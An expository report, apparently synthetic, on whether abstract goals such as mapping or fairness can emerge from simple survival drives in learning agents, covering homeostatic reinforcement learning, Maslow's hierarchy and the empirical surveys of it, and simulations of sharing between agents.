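# How abstract goals could grow out of simple survival drives in learning agents

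## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who study motivation in psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence share the problem of explaining how abstract goals arise from survival drives. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and chooses what to do, such as an animal, a person or a robot. Many agents start with a few simple drives, such as staying fed or charged. Human babies cry from hunger and cold, but as adults they also pursue abstract goals such as fairness and scientific knowledge. The question is whether an agent can develop such goals from simple drives through its own learning, and what would have to happen for it to do so.

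The example throughout this report is a robot that works in an office building. Its designers gave it two drives, to keep its battery charged and to keep its temperature near a comfortable value. At first it wanders. Then it learns that docking stations recharge it, and it seeks them out. Later it learns that knowing where the stations are saves time, so it starts to map the building. Suppose it then maps wings that contain no stations, and corrects the map whenever someone moves a wall. Has it come to care about the map itself, or is mapping still an indirect way to keep its battery charged?

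A real robot has done something like the early part of this story by learning how coloured lamps related to changes in its internal state. Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, put a small robot in an arena about two metres long, where a blue lamp marked a charging station and a red lamp marked a hot area. The robot had two internal variables, charge and temperature, both simulated so that a flat battery could not destroy the data. As it roamed, a memory of six yes-or-no entries recorded which colour coincided with which internal change, and the robot correctly linked blue with charge and red with heat. In a harder version, one lamp both charged the robot and heated it. The robot failed in one of 13 runs with the researchers' own decision mechanism, and in six of 13 with a simple controller that reacted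 at fixed thresholds. The robot built no map, and the researchers switched its learning off during the test runs. The later part of the story remains hypothetical.

### How such a robot learns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), reduces the problem to three signals between an agent and its environment. The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action. For the robot, this is where it stands, what its camera shows and how full its battery is. The action is what the agent does next. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses by a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each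 action in each state.

What the agent tries to maximise is the reward it will collect over the long run, with later rewards counting for less. If γ (the discount rate) is a number between 0 and 1, and R₁, R₂, R₃ are the next rewards in order, the total is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.39. With γ at 0, only the next reward would count, so the robot would never cross the building to reach a dock.

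The value function is the agent's estimate of this total from each state onward, assuming it keeps to its policy. Values are predictions of discounted future rewards and so depend on rewards, as the textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, explains, but agents choose actions by value. A robot that chose by immediate reward alone could not tell the corridor that leads to a dock from the one that leads to a broom cupboard.

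The values themselves have to come from experience, and the usual method is to learn from errors of prediction. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a later chapter of the same book, illustrates this with a drive home. You leave the office expecting a journey of 30 minutes. After 25 minutes you are stuck in a jam and expect another 25. You need not wait until you reach your door to learn that 30 was too low; the new estimate of 50 is already reason to raise the old one. In symbols, when the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward R, it changes its estimate V(s) by the rule

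V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where the bracket is the prediction error and α sets how far each error moves the estimate.

Under this rule, a place can gain a high value even if it never charges the robot's battery. Suppose a corridor leads to a doorway and the doorway to a dock, docking on a low battery earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, α is one half, and all values start at zero. On the first trip, the doorway's value rises to 0.5, but the corridor's stays at zero because the doorway's value was still zero when the robot reached it. On the second trip, the corridor's value rises to 0.225. After many trips, the doorway settles at 1 and the corridor at 0.9. The corridor's value is high because it leads to the doorway, which leads to the dock. A map of the building could gain a high value in the same way.

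### Drives, means and ends

This leaves open where the reward comes from. In standard reinforcement learning the designer chooses it, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. Sutton and Barto's example of a battery-powered robot shows how much this choice matters. The robot collects empty drink cans in an office, earning 1 for each can and losing 3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. Recharging earns nothing, so the robot recharges in order to keep collecting cans, which is what its designers wanted it to do. The mapping robot, by contrast, starts with only its battery to maintain and has to learn everything else.

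The reward for a robot of that kind can come from its body. Yoshida and his co-authors take their terms from the psychologist Clark Hull. Each regulated quantity has a set point, which is its target level. A need is a deviation from the set point, and a drive turns that need into motivated behaviour. The reward is positive when an event brings the body closer to its set points and negative when it moves the body further away. A primal drive, then, is an inborn or built-in tendency to keep a simple bodily or sensory quantity, such as energy, temperature or pain, within bounds.

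*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) gives the clearest definitions of means and ends. An end is an outcome that the agent values for itself. A means has no such value, and the agent pursues it only because it leads to an end. One outcome can be both, as when somebody runs for health and also enjoys running. Rigoli has good reason to avoid the word "goal" here. A volunteer in a psychology experiment who has to read out words while ignoring their colours has a goal in the ordinary sense, but she may attach no value to it and only want to please the experimenter. "Goal" is best kept as a loose term for whatever an agent steers towards, while "end" and "means" specify whether the agent pursues it for itself or for what it leads to.

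An abstract goal is defined over a learned concept that no simple sensor can measure. No instrument measures fairness, or knowledge of a building, the way a voltmeter measures charge, because the agent must have the concept before anything can count as more or less of it.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that abstract goals emerge from drives may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

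The most modest possibility is that behaviour becomes complex while the ends stay the same. The robot maps, plans routes and perhaps learns to visit the docks at quiet hours, all to regulate its charge and temperature. There is good evidence that this happens, at least in simulation. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) obtained adaptive behaviour from low-level motor control by optimising only the regulation of internal quantities. The 2025 article by Yoshida and colleagues treats whole-body movement as a side effect of such regulation, since an agent that must eat has to learn to move to where the food is. It also describes a simulation in which an animal learned to shiver at the sound of a bell that signalled cold. The shivering briefly moved the animal's temperature away from its set point, but its purpose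 was still to keep the temperature near that point. Odd or elaborate behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a new end.

A bolder claim is that a means becomes an end. The robot began to map because maps led to docks, and now it maps whether they do or not. Whether something is an end has little to do with how complex it is. A rat that presses a lever only to see a light is doing something very simple, but the light may still be an end for it. A robot could also draw a perfect map of a whole city without valuing any of it.

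The boldest claim is that the new end is abstract. Even a robot that mapped for the sake of mapping might value something concrete, such as driving along unfamiliar walls or seeing blank areas of its display fill up. One could test this by giving it an accurate floor plan. If it values knowing the building, it should check the doubtful spots and stop, because the plan supplies most of that knowledge, but if it values the activity, it will ignore the plan and keep driving. Evidence that a means has become an end does not show whether that end is abstract or concrete. The animal experiments that Rigoli reviews concern lights, tones and similar cues. He asks whether "being generous" or "respecting tradition" could become ends by the same route and suggests how, but he calls his explanation speculative and says it still needs testing.

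### The permanent battery

A simple experiment can distinguish complex behaviour that serves a drive from a means that has become an end. We can fit the robot with a battery that never runs down and see whether it still maps. Its charge now stays at the set point, so docking can't improve it, and a map that was valuable only for finding docks has lost its value. Mapping that was only a means should therefore die away, so if the robot keeps mapping, the map, or the making of it, has become an end.

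For comparison, Stovold and colleagues used a controller with fixed thresholds, which sends the robot towards the charging lamp only when its charge falls below a set level. With a permanent battery, the charge would never fall that low, so the robot would ignore the lamp.

The experiment needs more care with a robot that learns, because its map might also lead it to cool rooms, and mapping would then still serve the temperature drive. Keeping the whole building at one comfortable temperature prevents this. It also helps if driving warms the motors slightly, so that mapping serves the drive less well than standing still. Otherwise, every option could be worth zero, and the robot might keep mapping only because no other option is worth more.

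Learned values take time to fade after the battery swap. In the corridor example, each docking that brings no charge halves the doorway's value, so it takes seven dockings to push it below 0.01, and the corridor's value lags behind. Animals show a similar delay. Rigoli describes well-fed rats that pressed a lever for food as often as hungry ones did, and stopped only after receiving the food while full. The robot likewise has to visit the docks with its new battery and find that they no longer help it, so an afternoon of mapping straight after the swap proves very little. The answer also doesn't have to be yes or no. The robot may map less than before but still map, like the runner who runs for both health and pleasure.

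An agent built strictly to the textbook should in time fail this test. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the calculation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the agent's body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent learns its values from rewards. If the reward function (the fixed rule that scores what happens to the agent) contains nothing about maps, then mapping that takes effort and no longer leads to reward is a mistake, which further learning will correct. For a means to become an end, the agent needs another mechanism that makes a learned value work as a reward in its own right. Rigoli argues that animals have one. He writes that learning changes the "reward function", but he uses the term for the brain's own table of what is desirable, which experience can extend, whereas Sutton and Barto use it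 for a fixed rule. Rigoli's term "acquired incentive" avoids this confusion. It means an outcome that was neutral at first and became an end through learning.

### What counts as the agent's own doing

A designer can make a robot map forever by adding a reward of 1 for every newly charted room. The robot will then map even with a battery that never runs out, but no means has become an end, because the higher goal was in the reward function from the start. The claim that abstract goals arise through the agent's own dynamics excludes this case.

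A less blatant case is intrinsic motivation, an internal reward that engineers often give agents for reaching unexplored states or for being surprised. Yoshida and colleagues regard it as a useful complement to bodily drives because it helps an agent find resources. But a robot with this reward has curiosity built in as a goal, so if it still maps its surroundings when its battery never runs out, the reward is the most likely explanation. Similarly, if a designer writes a reward for each level of Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, from food and safety up to self-actualisation, the upper levels are built in too. Even impressive behaviour from such a robot would not show that they grow out of the lower ones.

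Sutton and Barto object to rewarding intermediate steps because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Similarly, a robot rewarded enough for each room it charts may chart rooms until its battery dies. The designer of the mapping robot can still choose its drives, its learning rule and the building it lives in, all of which will influence what it comes to pursue. The reward function may score charge and temperature but must contain no term for maps.

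## Maslow's hierarchy as a theory of motivation

Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs is the best-known theory of how people move from satisfying hunger to pursuing higher goals. In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) proposed that people have at least five sets of basic needs, which come to dominate behaviour in a rough order. He drew mainly on his clinical experience, complained that sound data were scarce, and offered the theory as a programme for research. He expanded it in *Motivation and Personality* (1954).

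Maslow's text doesn't support reading the hierarchy as a recipe for the mapping robot. On that reading, if the robot had a drive to stay charged and its battery were kept full, a drive to learn about the building should emerge.

### The five needs and their order

The table lists the five needs from the bottom up. The last column gives Maslow's guess at how far an average citizen has satisfied each one. He called these figures arbitrary and meant them only as an illustration.

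| Need | What it covers | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological | Food, water, sleep, a steady body temperature | 85% |
| Safety | Protection from harm, and an orderly, predictable world | 70% |
| Love | Affection given and received, a place in a group | 50% |
| Esteem | Achievement and self-respect, and the respect of others | 40% |
| Self-actualisation | Becoming what one is capable of becoming | 10% |

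Most of the physiological needs are primal drives. Maslow drew on the physiologist Walter Cannon, who had described how the body keeps the levels of water, salt and sugar in the blood steady. But Maslow refused to take hunger as the model for human motivation in general. He thought hunger was unusual because it has an identifiable place in the body and works fairly independently of other motives. Self-actualisation has no comparable bodily measure, and its content differs from person to person. One person may want to be an ideal mother, and another may want to paint or invent things.

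Maslow's central claim is that an unmet lower need takes precedence over higher ones, which he called prepotency. Someone who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will most probably want food more than anything else. In extreme hunger, food dominates what the person remembers and perceives, and they imagine utopia as a place with plenty to eat. Once the person eats regularly, hunger no longer directs their behaviour and the need for safety emerges. In Maslow's theory, a satisfied need no longer motivates, so gratification matters as much as deprivation. He also warned against treating emergencies as typical. He thought that chronic extreme hunger was rare in most known societies, and that psychologists who studied hungry rats had attributed the rats' motives to people.

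A higher need can emerge before the lower one is fully met. In another of Maslow's numerical illustrations, need B may not be visible at all when need A is 10 per cent satisfied. B may have emerged by 5 per cent when A is 25 per cent satisfied, and by 90 per cent when A is 75 per cent satisfied. Most people therefore have all five needs partly met and partly unmet.

These numbers suggest a simple formula, though Maslow wrote none. Let s be the satisfaction of the lower need, u the full strength of the higher need when nothing holds it back, and g(s) the share of that strength that gets through. Then

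strength of the higher need = g(s) × u

where g(0.10) = 0, g(0.25) = 0.05 and g(0.75) = 0.90. Suppose the office robot had a need to know its building, with a full strength of 0.8. At a quarter charge, the need would pull on its behaviour with a strength of 0.04, and at three-quarters charge with a strength of 0.72. A robot like this would look as if it had grown curious while it charged.

### Priority and origin

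Maslow's theory concerns g, the rule that decides when a need can act, but it doesn't explain where u comes from. The robot with only two drives, for charge and temperature, has no need to know the building, so u is zero for that need. Multiplying zero by 0.90 still gives zero, so a full battery will never produce an interest in maps.

A "Maslow-style hierarchy problem" for a learning agent therefore includes two problems: priority, or which of the agent's goals should govern its behaviour now, and origin, or how the agent came to have those goals. A designer can solve the first completely without making progress on the second. *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023), for instance, simulates an agent that always pursues its lowest unmet need, but all five needs were specified in advance. Priority may not require a ranking, since it can follow from the shape of the function that turns a bodily deficit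 into a drive.

Maslow came to regard the higher needs as inborn. In *Motivation and Personality* he called the basic needs "instinctoid", meaning that they have an inborn core that learning and culture can easily overwhelm. He was more guarded in his 1943 paper, where the problems he had no space to discuss included the origin of the basic needs, the role of conditioning, and the relation of his theory to Gordon Allport's idea of functional autonomy. Allport, a personality psychologist, held that a motive can outlive the need that first gave rise to it, so that a means becomes an end. For example, a sailor who went to sea for a living may later long for the sea itself.

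One passage in the paper tries to trace an abstract concern back to a lower need. Young children become anxious when their parents treat them unfairly, and Maslow suggested that the unfairness may matter less to them than the sign that their world is unreliable. On this account, their concern for fairness serves their need for safety. Maslow treated justice, honesty and freedom of inquiry in adults similarly. He saw them as conditions for satisfying the basic needs and thought people defend them almost as fiercely as the needs themselves, but he did not quite consider them ends.

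Maslow went further with knowledge, the case closest to the mapping robot. He first treated thinking and learning as tools for meeting other needs, and the search for knowledge as partly a search for safety. Then he noticed that people often pursue knowledge even when it puts them in great danger, which they should not do if knowledge were only a means to safety. This is the same kind of reasoning as the permanent-battery test. Maslow then proposed, "rather tentatively", a separate basic desire to know, followed by a further desire to understand, instead of asking how what might have been a means had become an end. He admitted he had evidence for this only in intelligent people.

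Maslow may have been right to include needs beyond the bodily ones. Rigoli reviews the evidence for inborn motives of this kind and finds support for two groups, social and cognitive. In every culture studied, very young children help others without prompting and seek bonds and joint attention with adults. They also often pursue novelty and surprise when doing so brings no other benefit. These findings make it less likely that each child has to build curiosity or affection out of hunger. They do not establish that self-actualisation is inborn, or that the needs come in Maslow's order. They also make people a poorer model for the robot, because a baby seems to start with more than drives for food and warmth.

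### Three hard cases for prepotency

Maslow said the order was less rigid than his summary implied, and he listed seven kinds of exception. In one mild kind, a person seems to put esteem above love but may be seeking respect only because strong people seem more lovable. Esteem is then a means to love, and the order stands. Other people permanently lose a need. Someone who has lived through chronic unemployment may be content for life with enough food, and Maslow thought that infants starved of love in their first months could lose the capacity for affection, much as some animals lose a reflex that they fail to exercise early. People who put a higher need first while the lower one is still unmet are the most serious challenge to the theory.

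In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in a dispute over their status and treatment in prison. Maslow's claim was about what people want when they lack two things, and he pointed out that many influences besides wants determine what they do. On this account, a hunger striker might want food above all and still refuse it. But this defence would protect the theory from almost any behaviour that seemed to contradict it. It also fits badly with Maslow's own description of extreme hunger, in which a starving man has no interest except food, because a prisoner who still refuses meals after fifty days clearly has another interest.

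Maslow explained martyrs mainly by proposing that people who were secure in childhood, above all in their first two years, can tolerate deprivation later and so give up a great deal for an ideal. If he was right, hunger strikers who hold out should have had more secure childhoods than those who give in, but he offered no such comparison. His explanation also changes what prepotency means. The lower needs would have to be met first in a person's development, but an adult could then put an ideal ahead of them at a given moment.

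The prisoners also pose a problem for Maslow's view of justice. If justice matters only because it protects the basic needs, a man who dies for it can no longer satisfy any of his own. He may be protecting other people's needs. If not, he values justice for its own sake, and the theory doesn't explain how he came to.

The starving artist is an easier case because Maslow conceded it. He wrote that in some people the drive to create seems stronger than anything that opposes it, and that it appears in spite of unmet needs. Not every poor painter is an example, since Maslow noted that people may also create for money or to make up for something missing in their lives. A painter who would gladly take an office job at the same pay is painting for money. But if she turns the job down and goes hungry, neither the existence nor the strength of her creative drive depends on her being fed. Similarly,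 if the robot kept mapping on a nearly empty battery, it would break Maslow's order of priority, but this would not show whether it had learned its interest in maps or a designer had put it there.

Maslow's seven exceptions don't include parents who go without food so that their children can eat. Whether these parents break his rule depends on how we classify their motive. He said the need for love includes giving love, which would put love above hunger here. But he also mentioned maternal behaviour in animals alongside the physiological drives. If human parental care belongs there, two needs on the same level are competing and the order of needs isn't reversed. A theory of priority shouldn't depend so heavily on how a motive is classified. Most cases are also less extreme. A parent who skips supper is still largely fed, so by Maslow's own numbers the need for love is near full strength and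 can outweigh the remaining hunger. Only a parent who keeps giving food away while starving would be clear evidence against his theory.

### What the surveys found

The theory has been highly influential for more than 70 years despite very limited empirical support, according to Illinois State University's account of Maslow's work. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reached a similar conclusion decades earlier in their research review, *Maslow Reconsidered* (1976). They examined ten studies that used factor analysis, a statistical method that can check whether people's answers about needs cluster into Maslow's five groups, and three studies that asked people to rank their needs. Together, the studies gave the hierarchy only partial support.

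Wahba and Bridwell also looked at the two claims that make the hierarchy a theory of motivation. The first is that the most deprived need dominates, so people should attach most importance to whatever they lack most. Many studies that surveyed people once found no clear evidence of this, except for self-actualisation. The second is that satisfying one need activates the next, so people whose lower needs become better satisfied should start to care more about higher ones. Studies that followed the same people over time did not find this either. These results weaken the theory but do not refute it. Much of the research relied on questionnaires given to employees, whose pay already covered their food, so it was a poor test of Maslow's claim that severe hunger crowds out everything else. The measures of need were also weak.

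Louis Tay and Ed Diener covered a far wider range of living conditions in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), using Gallup survey data from more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. They compared how far people had met six needs (food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy) with how they felt and how they rated their lives. Meeting these needs was associated with higher well-being in every region of the world. Food and shelter had the strongest link with how people rated their lives overall, while social support and respect had the strongest link with positive feelings.

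Tay and Diener's most relevant finding for Maslow's theory is that the benefit of meeting one need was largely independent of whether people had met the others. Even among people who were short of food, those with friends tended to feel better. On a strict reading of prepotency, friendship should count for little until people have enough to eat. But Tay and Diener measured well-being, and a hungry person may feel better for having friends and still spend the whole day looking for food. Their survey is therefore strong evidence that higher needs matter to people whose lower needs are unmet, but weaker evidence about which need controls what people do, which is what an agent's designer has to decide.

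### Rival lists of needs

Douglas Kenrick and colleagues kept the hierarchy but rebuilt it on evolutionary theory in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (2010). Their version starts with immediate physiological needs and self-protection, then moves up through affiliation, status, finding a mate and keeping a mate to parenting at the top. The levels overlap, so later motives do not replace earlier ones, and signs of a threat or an opportunity can make any motive the priority. This version accounts for the hungry parent better than Maslow's does, because parenting is a motive in its own right and a crying child can activate it even when the parent is hungry.

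The revision removed self-actualisation from the top. Kenrick and colleagues argued that it has no separate evolutionary function, because much of what people call self-actualisation, such as making art, can bring status, which can help attract a mate. Several psychologists objected in the same journal. Christopher Peterson and Nansook Park replied with *What Happened to Self-Actualization?*, and Selin Kesebir, Jesse Graham and Shigehiro Oishi argued, as Maslow had, that a theory of human needs should centre on humans rather than animals.

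This dispute comes partly from the difference between what a motive evolved for and what a person wants. Evolution may have favoured painters because painting won them status, but a painter may still value painting for itself. In *Individual Perceptions of Self-Actualization* (2017), Jaimie Krems, Kenrick and Rebecca Neel later asked people what they would be doing if they were realising their full potential. Across three studies, people most often linked realising their potential with gaining status. This gives the revision some support as an account of what people want, although people may be wrong about their own motives.

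Kenrick's version does explain where motives come from. Natural selection produced them, and each becomes active at the appropriate stage of life. But this explains how a species got its motives over many generations. It would not help a robot that has to acquire new goals within its own lifetime, unless a designer built in the motives that evolution would otherwise have supplied.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, did not rank needs as Maslow did. They identify three basic psychological needs, which are competence, relatedness (being connected to other people) and autonomy (acting from one's own choice). They regard all three as innate and hold that people need all of them to flourish, in no fixed order. Tay and Diener's finding that needs contribute separately to well-being fits this theory better than it fits Maslow's hierarchy.

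Deci and Ryan also describe how people adopt new values, which they call internalisation. A student who enters medicine to please her parents may come to believe in the work and adopt its aims as her own. Deci and Ryan still class her motivation as extrinsic if she studies for what the work achieves rather than because she enjoys studying. Their account of internalisation also relies on innate needs for connection and autonomy, which a robot with drives only for charge and temperature lacks.

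## Survival drives as quantities to be regulated

A robot with two drives has to decide which to serve first, and homeostatic reinforcement learning offers a way to do this without ranking needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2011) proposed it in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* to combine two older theories. Theories of homeostasis, the process by which bodies hold quantities such as temperature and blood sugar steady, describe how animals correct deviations from set points, but they do not explain how the need to eat leads to a successful search for food. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal could learn such a search, but it requires a reward, which Keramati and Gutkin derived from the body's set points.

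Hull argued in the 1940s that animals act to reduce their drives. Keramati and Gutkin turned this idea into equations that a learning agent can use, and developed them in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

### Reward as a fall in drive

The internal state H is a list of numbers, such as h₁ for the robot's charge and h₂ for its temperature. Each has a set point, h*₁ and h*₂. The drive D is a single number for how far the whole body is from its set points:

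D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

To calculate it, take each deviation, raise it to the power n, add the results and take the m-th root. The modeller chooses n and m. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance between the body's state and its set points. The reward for whatever happens between one moment and the next is the fall in drive:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

The robot therefore gets a positive reward for docking when its battery is low. If the battery is already at its set point, more charge pushes it past that point and the reward is negative.

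There is an obvious worry about this definition. If the robot earns reward by recharging, it might run its battery down on purpose so that it can recharge again. Keramati and Gutkin proved that it has no reason to, provided that it discounts later rewards. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂, D₃ the drives at the following steps. The discounted total of rewards is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

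Every drive after D₀ appears twice, first with a minus sign and then with a plus sign and one more factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, so it can increase G only by reducing the last bracket, the discounted sum of the body's deviations. Maximising reward and keeping the body near its set points are therefore the same task.

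Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second term disappears. Suppose two robots each start with a drive of 10 and end with a drive of 0 three steps later. The first robot's drive falls to 5, then to 0, and stays there. The second's rises to 20, stays there for a step, and then drops to 0. With γ at 1, both get a total reward of 10, because the second robot loses 10 when its drive rises and gains 20 when it falls. With γ at 0.9, the first gets 9.5 and the second gets 6.2.

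Keramati and Gutkin take this as an explanation of why animals discount the future, but that goes further than the proof does. Discounting is necessary here because the reward is a change in drive. A robot penalized at every step by the size of its drive would lose 5 on the direct route and 40 on the other, so it would prefer the direct route even without discounting. There is still a practical case for using the change in drive as the reward. Yoshida and colleagues compared definitions of reward in their 2021 work on embodied agents, and those based on the difference in drive performed best.

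### Urgency without a ranking

The exponents n and m determine which need comes first. Take n = 4 and m = 2, and suppose the robot's charge is 10 units below its set point and its temperature 2 units above. The drive is √(10⁴ + 2⁴), or about 100.08. One unit of charge reduces the drive to √(9⁴ + 2⁴), about 81.10, and gives a reward of about 19. One unit of cooling reduces it to √(10⁴ + 1⁴), about 100.01, and gives a reward of about 0.07, so the reward for charging is roughly 250 times as large. Once the charge is also only 2 units off, one unit of charge or cooling gives a reward of about 1.5.

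| Charge off by | Temperature off by | Exponents | One unit of charge earns | One unit of cooling earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | n = 4, m = 2 | 18.98 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2 | n = 4, m = 2 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 10 | n = 4, m = 2 | 0.07 | 18.98 |
| 10 | 2 | n = 2, m = 2 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2 | n = 1, m = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the drive is a plain sum of deviations, so a robot with a nearly flat battery gains as much from cooling as from charging. Priority for the urgent need comes from the curvature of the drive function.

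Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1, and both parts of this condition match observed animal behaviour. Because n is larger than m, a given amount of food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and hungrier rats do work harder for food. Because m is larger than 1, a large unmet need lowers the reward for meeting a different one. In the example, a low battery cuts the reward for a unit of cooling from 1.5 to 0.07. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a calcium shortage reduces animals' appetite for phosphorus.

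This resembles Maslow's prepotency, except that the order depends on the size of the deviation, not the kind of need. Swapping the two deviations in the table makes cooling win by the same margin that charging did. George Konidaris and Andrew Barto had earlier set the order by hand by giving each drive a priority weight, as Laurençon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) explain in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*. The curved function makes such weights unnecessary.

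The designer can still influence priorities somewhat by choosing the units. If the robot measures its temperature in half-degrees, a deviation of 2 becomes 4, and cooling by one whole degree earns a reward of about 1.2 instead of 0.07. For an animal, evolution would have had to set the scale. The agent also acts on long-run value, so the reward for a single step doesn't determine what it does. A robot heading to a distant dock may well stop in a cool room on the way.

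The drive function determines how to prioritize the quantities it contains, but it does not explain where new goals come from, because changing its exponents cannot add a term for something new, such as maps.

### Anticipation and taste

Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals act before they have any deficit. In a 1980 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a distinctive signal before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response, because a small deviation now lowers their reward less than a large one later. Warming up had been a means of keeping temperature steady, and the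 rats' response weakened after four sessions without ethanol, when it no longer served that purpose.

Hull's theory also predicts that feeding an animal through a vein should be rewarding, because it reduces hunger, but experiments found that it is not. Similarly, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not a key that sent the same amount straight into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by supposing that the brain calculates reward from an estimate, based on taste and smell, of what the food or drink will do to the body. On this account, saccharin is attractive because it tastes nourishing. A robot could make the same mistake if its reward came from a sensor in its charging plug and some docks triggered the sensor without supplying current. The equivalence between reward and stability holds only while the estimates are right on average.

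To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, which the agent receives however hungry it is. If the drive is the squared deviation from the set point and each portion has size K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). A bonus of 4 on portions of 1 unit would make the agent keep its food level around a point 2 units too high. The agent does pursue something beyond what its body needs, but the bonus was in the reward function from the start.

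### Agents that regulate themselves

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the body's internal state doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so an agent that reached its set points could stop acting for good. Laurençon and colleagues gave their simulated agent a body that constantly runs down, and proved that maximising reward still minimises deviation from the set points in continuous time. They placed the agent in a two-dimensional world with resources at fixed, hidden locations. The agent was given its distance from its set points, but had to learn how its body reacted to each action. After training, they plotted the future deviation the agent predicted from each location. When the agent lacked a resource, it predicted less deviation near that resource.

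An agent of this kind includes its internal state in its value estimates, so it can value a dock highly when its battery is low and only slightly when the battery is full, without unlearning anything. In the permanent-battery test, it would still need time to learn that the new battery never drains, because its estimates for a full battery allow for the charge it expects to lose.

*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurençon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer experiment with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. The agent started with very little of either. It could walk, run, eat and sleep, but muscle fatigue eventually stopped it from moving, and after too long without rest it could only sleep. At first both resources fell below zero, which would presumably have killed an animal, but the simulation continued. By 6,000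 steps the agent was beginning to hold the first resource near its set point, and by 8,000 the second was approaching its own. By 14,000 the agent's behaviour had levelled off, and it walked directly to whichever resource it was short of. Fatigue did not count towards the drive, so the agent chose to rest only to keep feeding itself.

Other agents have had richer senses and bodies. Yoshida's (2018) agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable from a single reward formula, in some cases using visual input. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, worked on extending the method from small problems to complex sensory input and continuous control of movement. A simple reward for capturing food, by contrast, is the same for every meal, so it gives an agent no reason to stop eating.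 According to Laurençon and colleagues, such a reward did not lead the 2021 embodied agents to regulate themselves.

Two papers make broader suggestions. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* claims that agents can keep acquiring new skills from bodily information and motivation alone. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* is closer to the mapping robot. It discusses whether an agent that only regulates its body might start exploring and form a model of its surroundings inside its network, though the architecture it describes is hypothetical. If this worked, the robot would make a map without being asked, but the map would still be a means of regulating its body.

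### Separate learners for separate drives

All these agents combine their needs into one drive. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues instead divided the agent into parts that each learned to satisfy one need and competed over which action to take. Yoshida and colleagues report in their 2025 review that this made learning more efficient in complex environments.

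Splitting the drive among separate learners gives the most urgent need less priority, but that need can still come first. If the office robot has one learner for charge and another for temperature, with the same exponents as before, each drive is the square of its deviation. With charge 10 units off and temperature 2 off, a unit of charge gives the first learner a reward of 100 − 81 = 19, and a unit of cooling gives the second a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. Charging still comes first, but its reward is about six times as large instead of 250 times, because a low battery no longer reduces the reward for cooling. Splitting the drive doesn't change what each learner pursues, which is still a single set point.

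### When another agent's hunger counts

Sharing food looks like a higher goal than eating it. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested when self-regulating agents will share. Their simplest simulation had two agents whose energy was either high or low. High energy fell to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step. One agent, the possessor, controlled the food. At each step it could eat, which made its own energy high, or pass the food, which made its partner's energy high. The partner could not act. The simulation ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

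Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor, with 20 runs of each. The first responded only to its own energy. The second could also see its partner's energy. In the third, the partner's drive counted towards the possessor's own, but the possessor could not see the partner's energy:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The fourth had both the sight and the coupling. Only the two versions with coupling learned to share and kept both agents alive for long periods. Seeing that the partner was starving made no difference by itself. The third version passed food often and indiscriminately, while the fourth passed it mainly when the partner was low.

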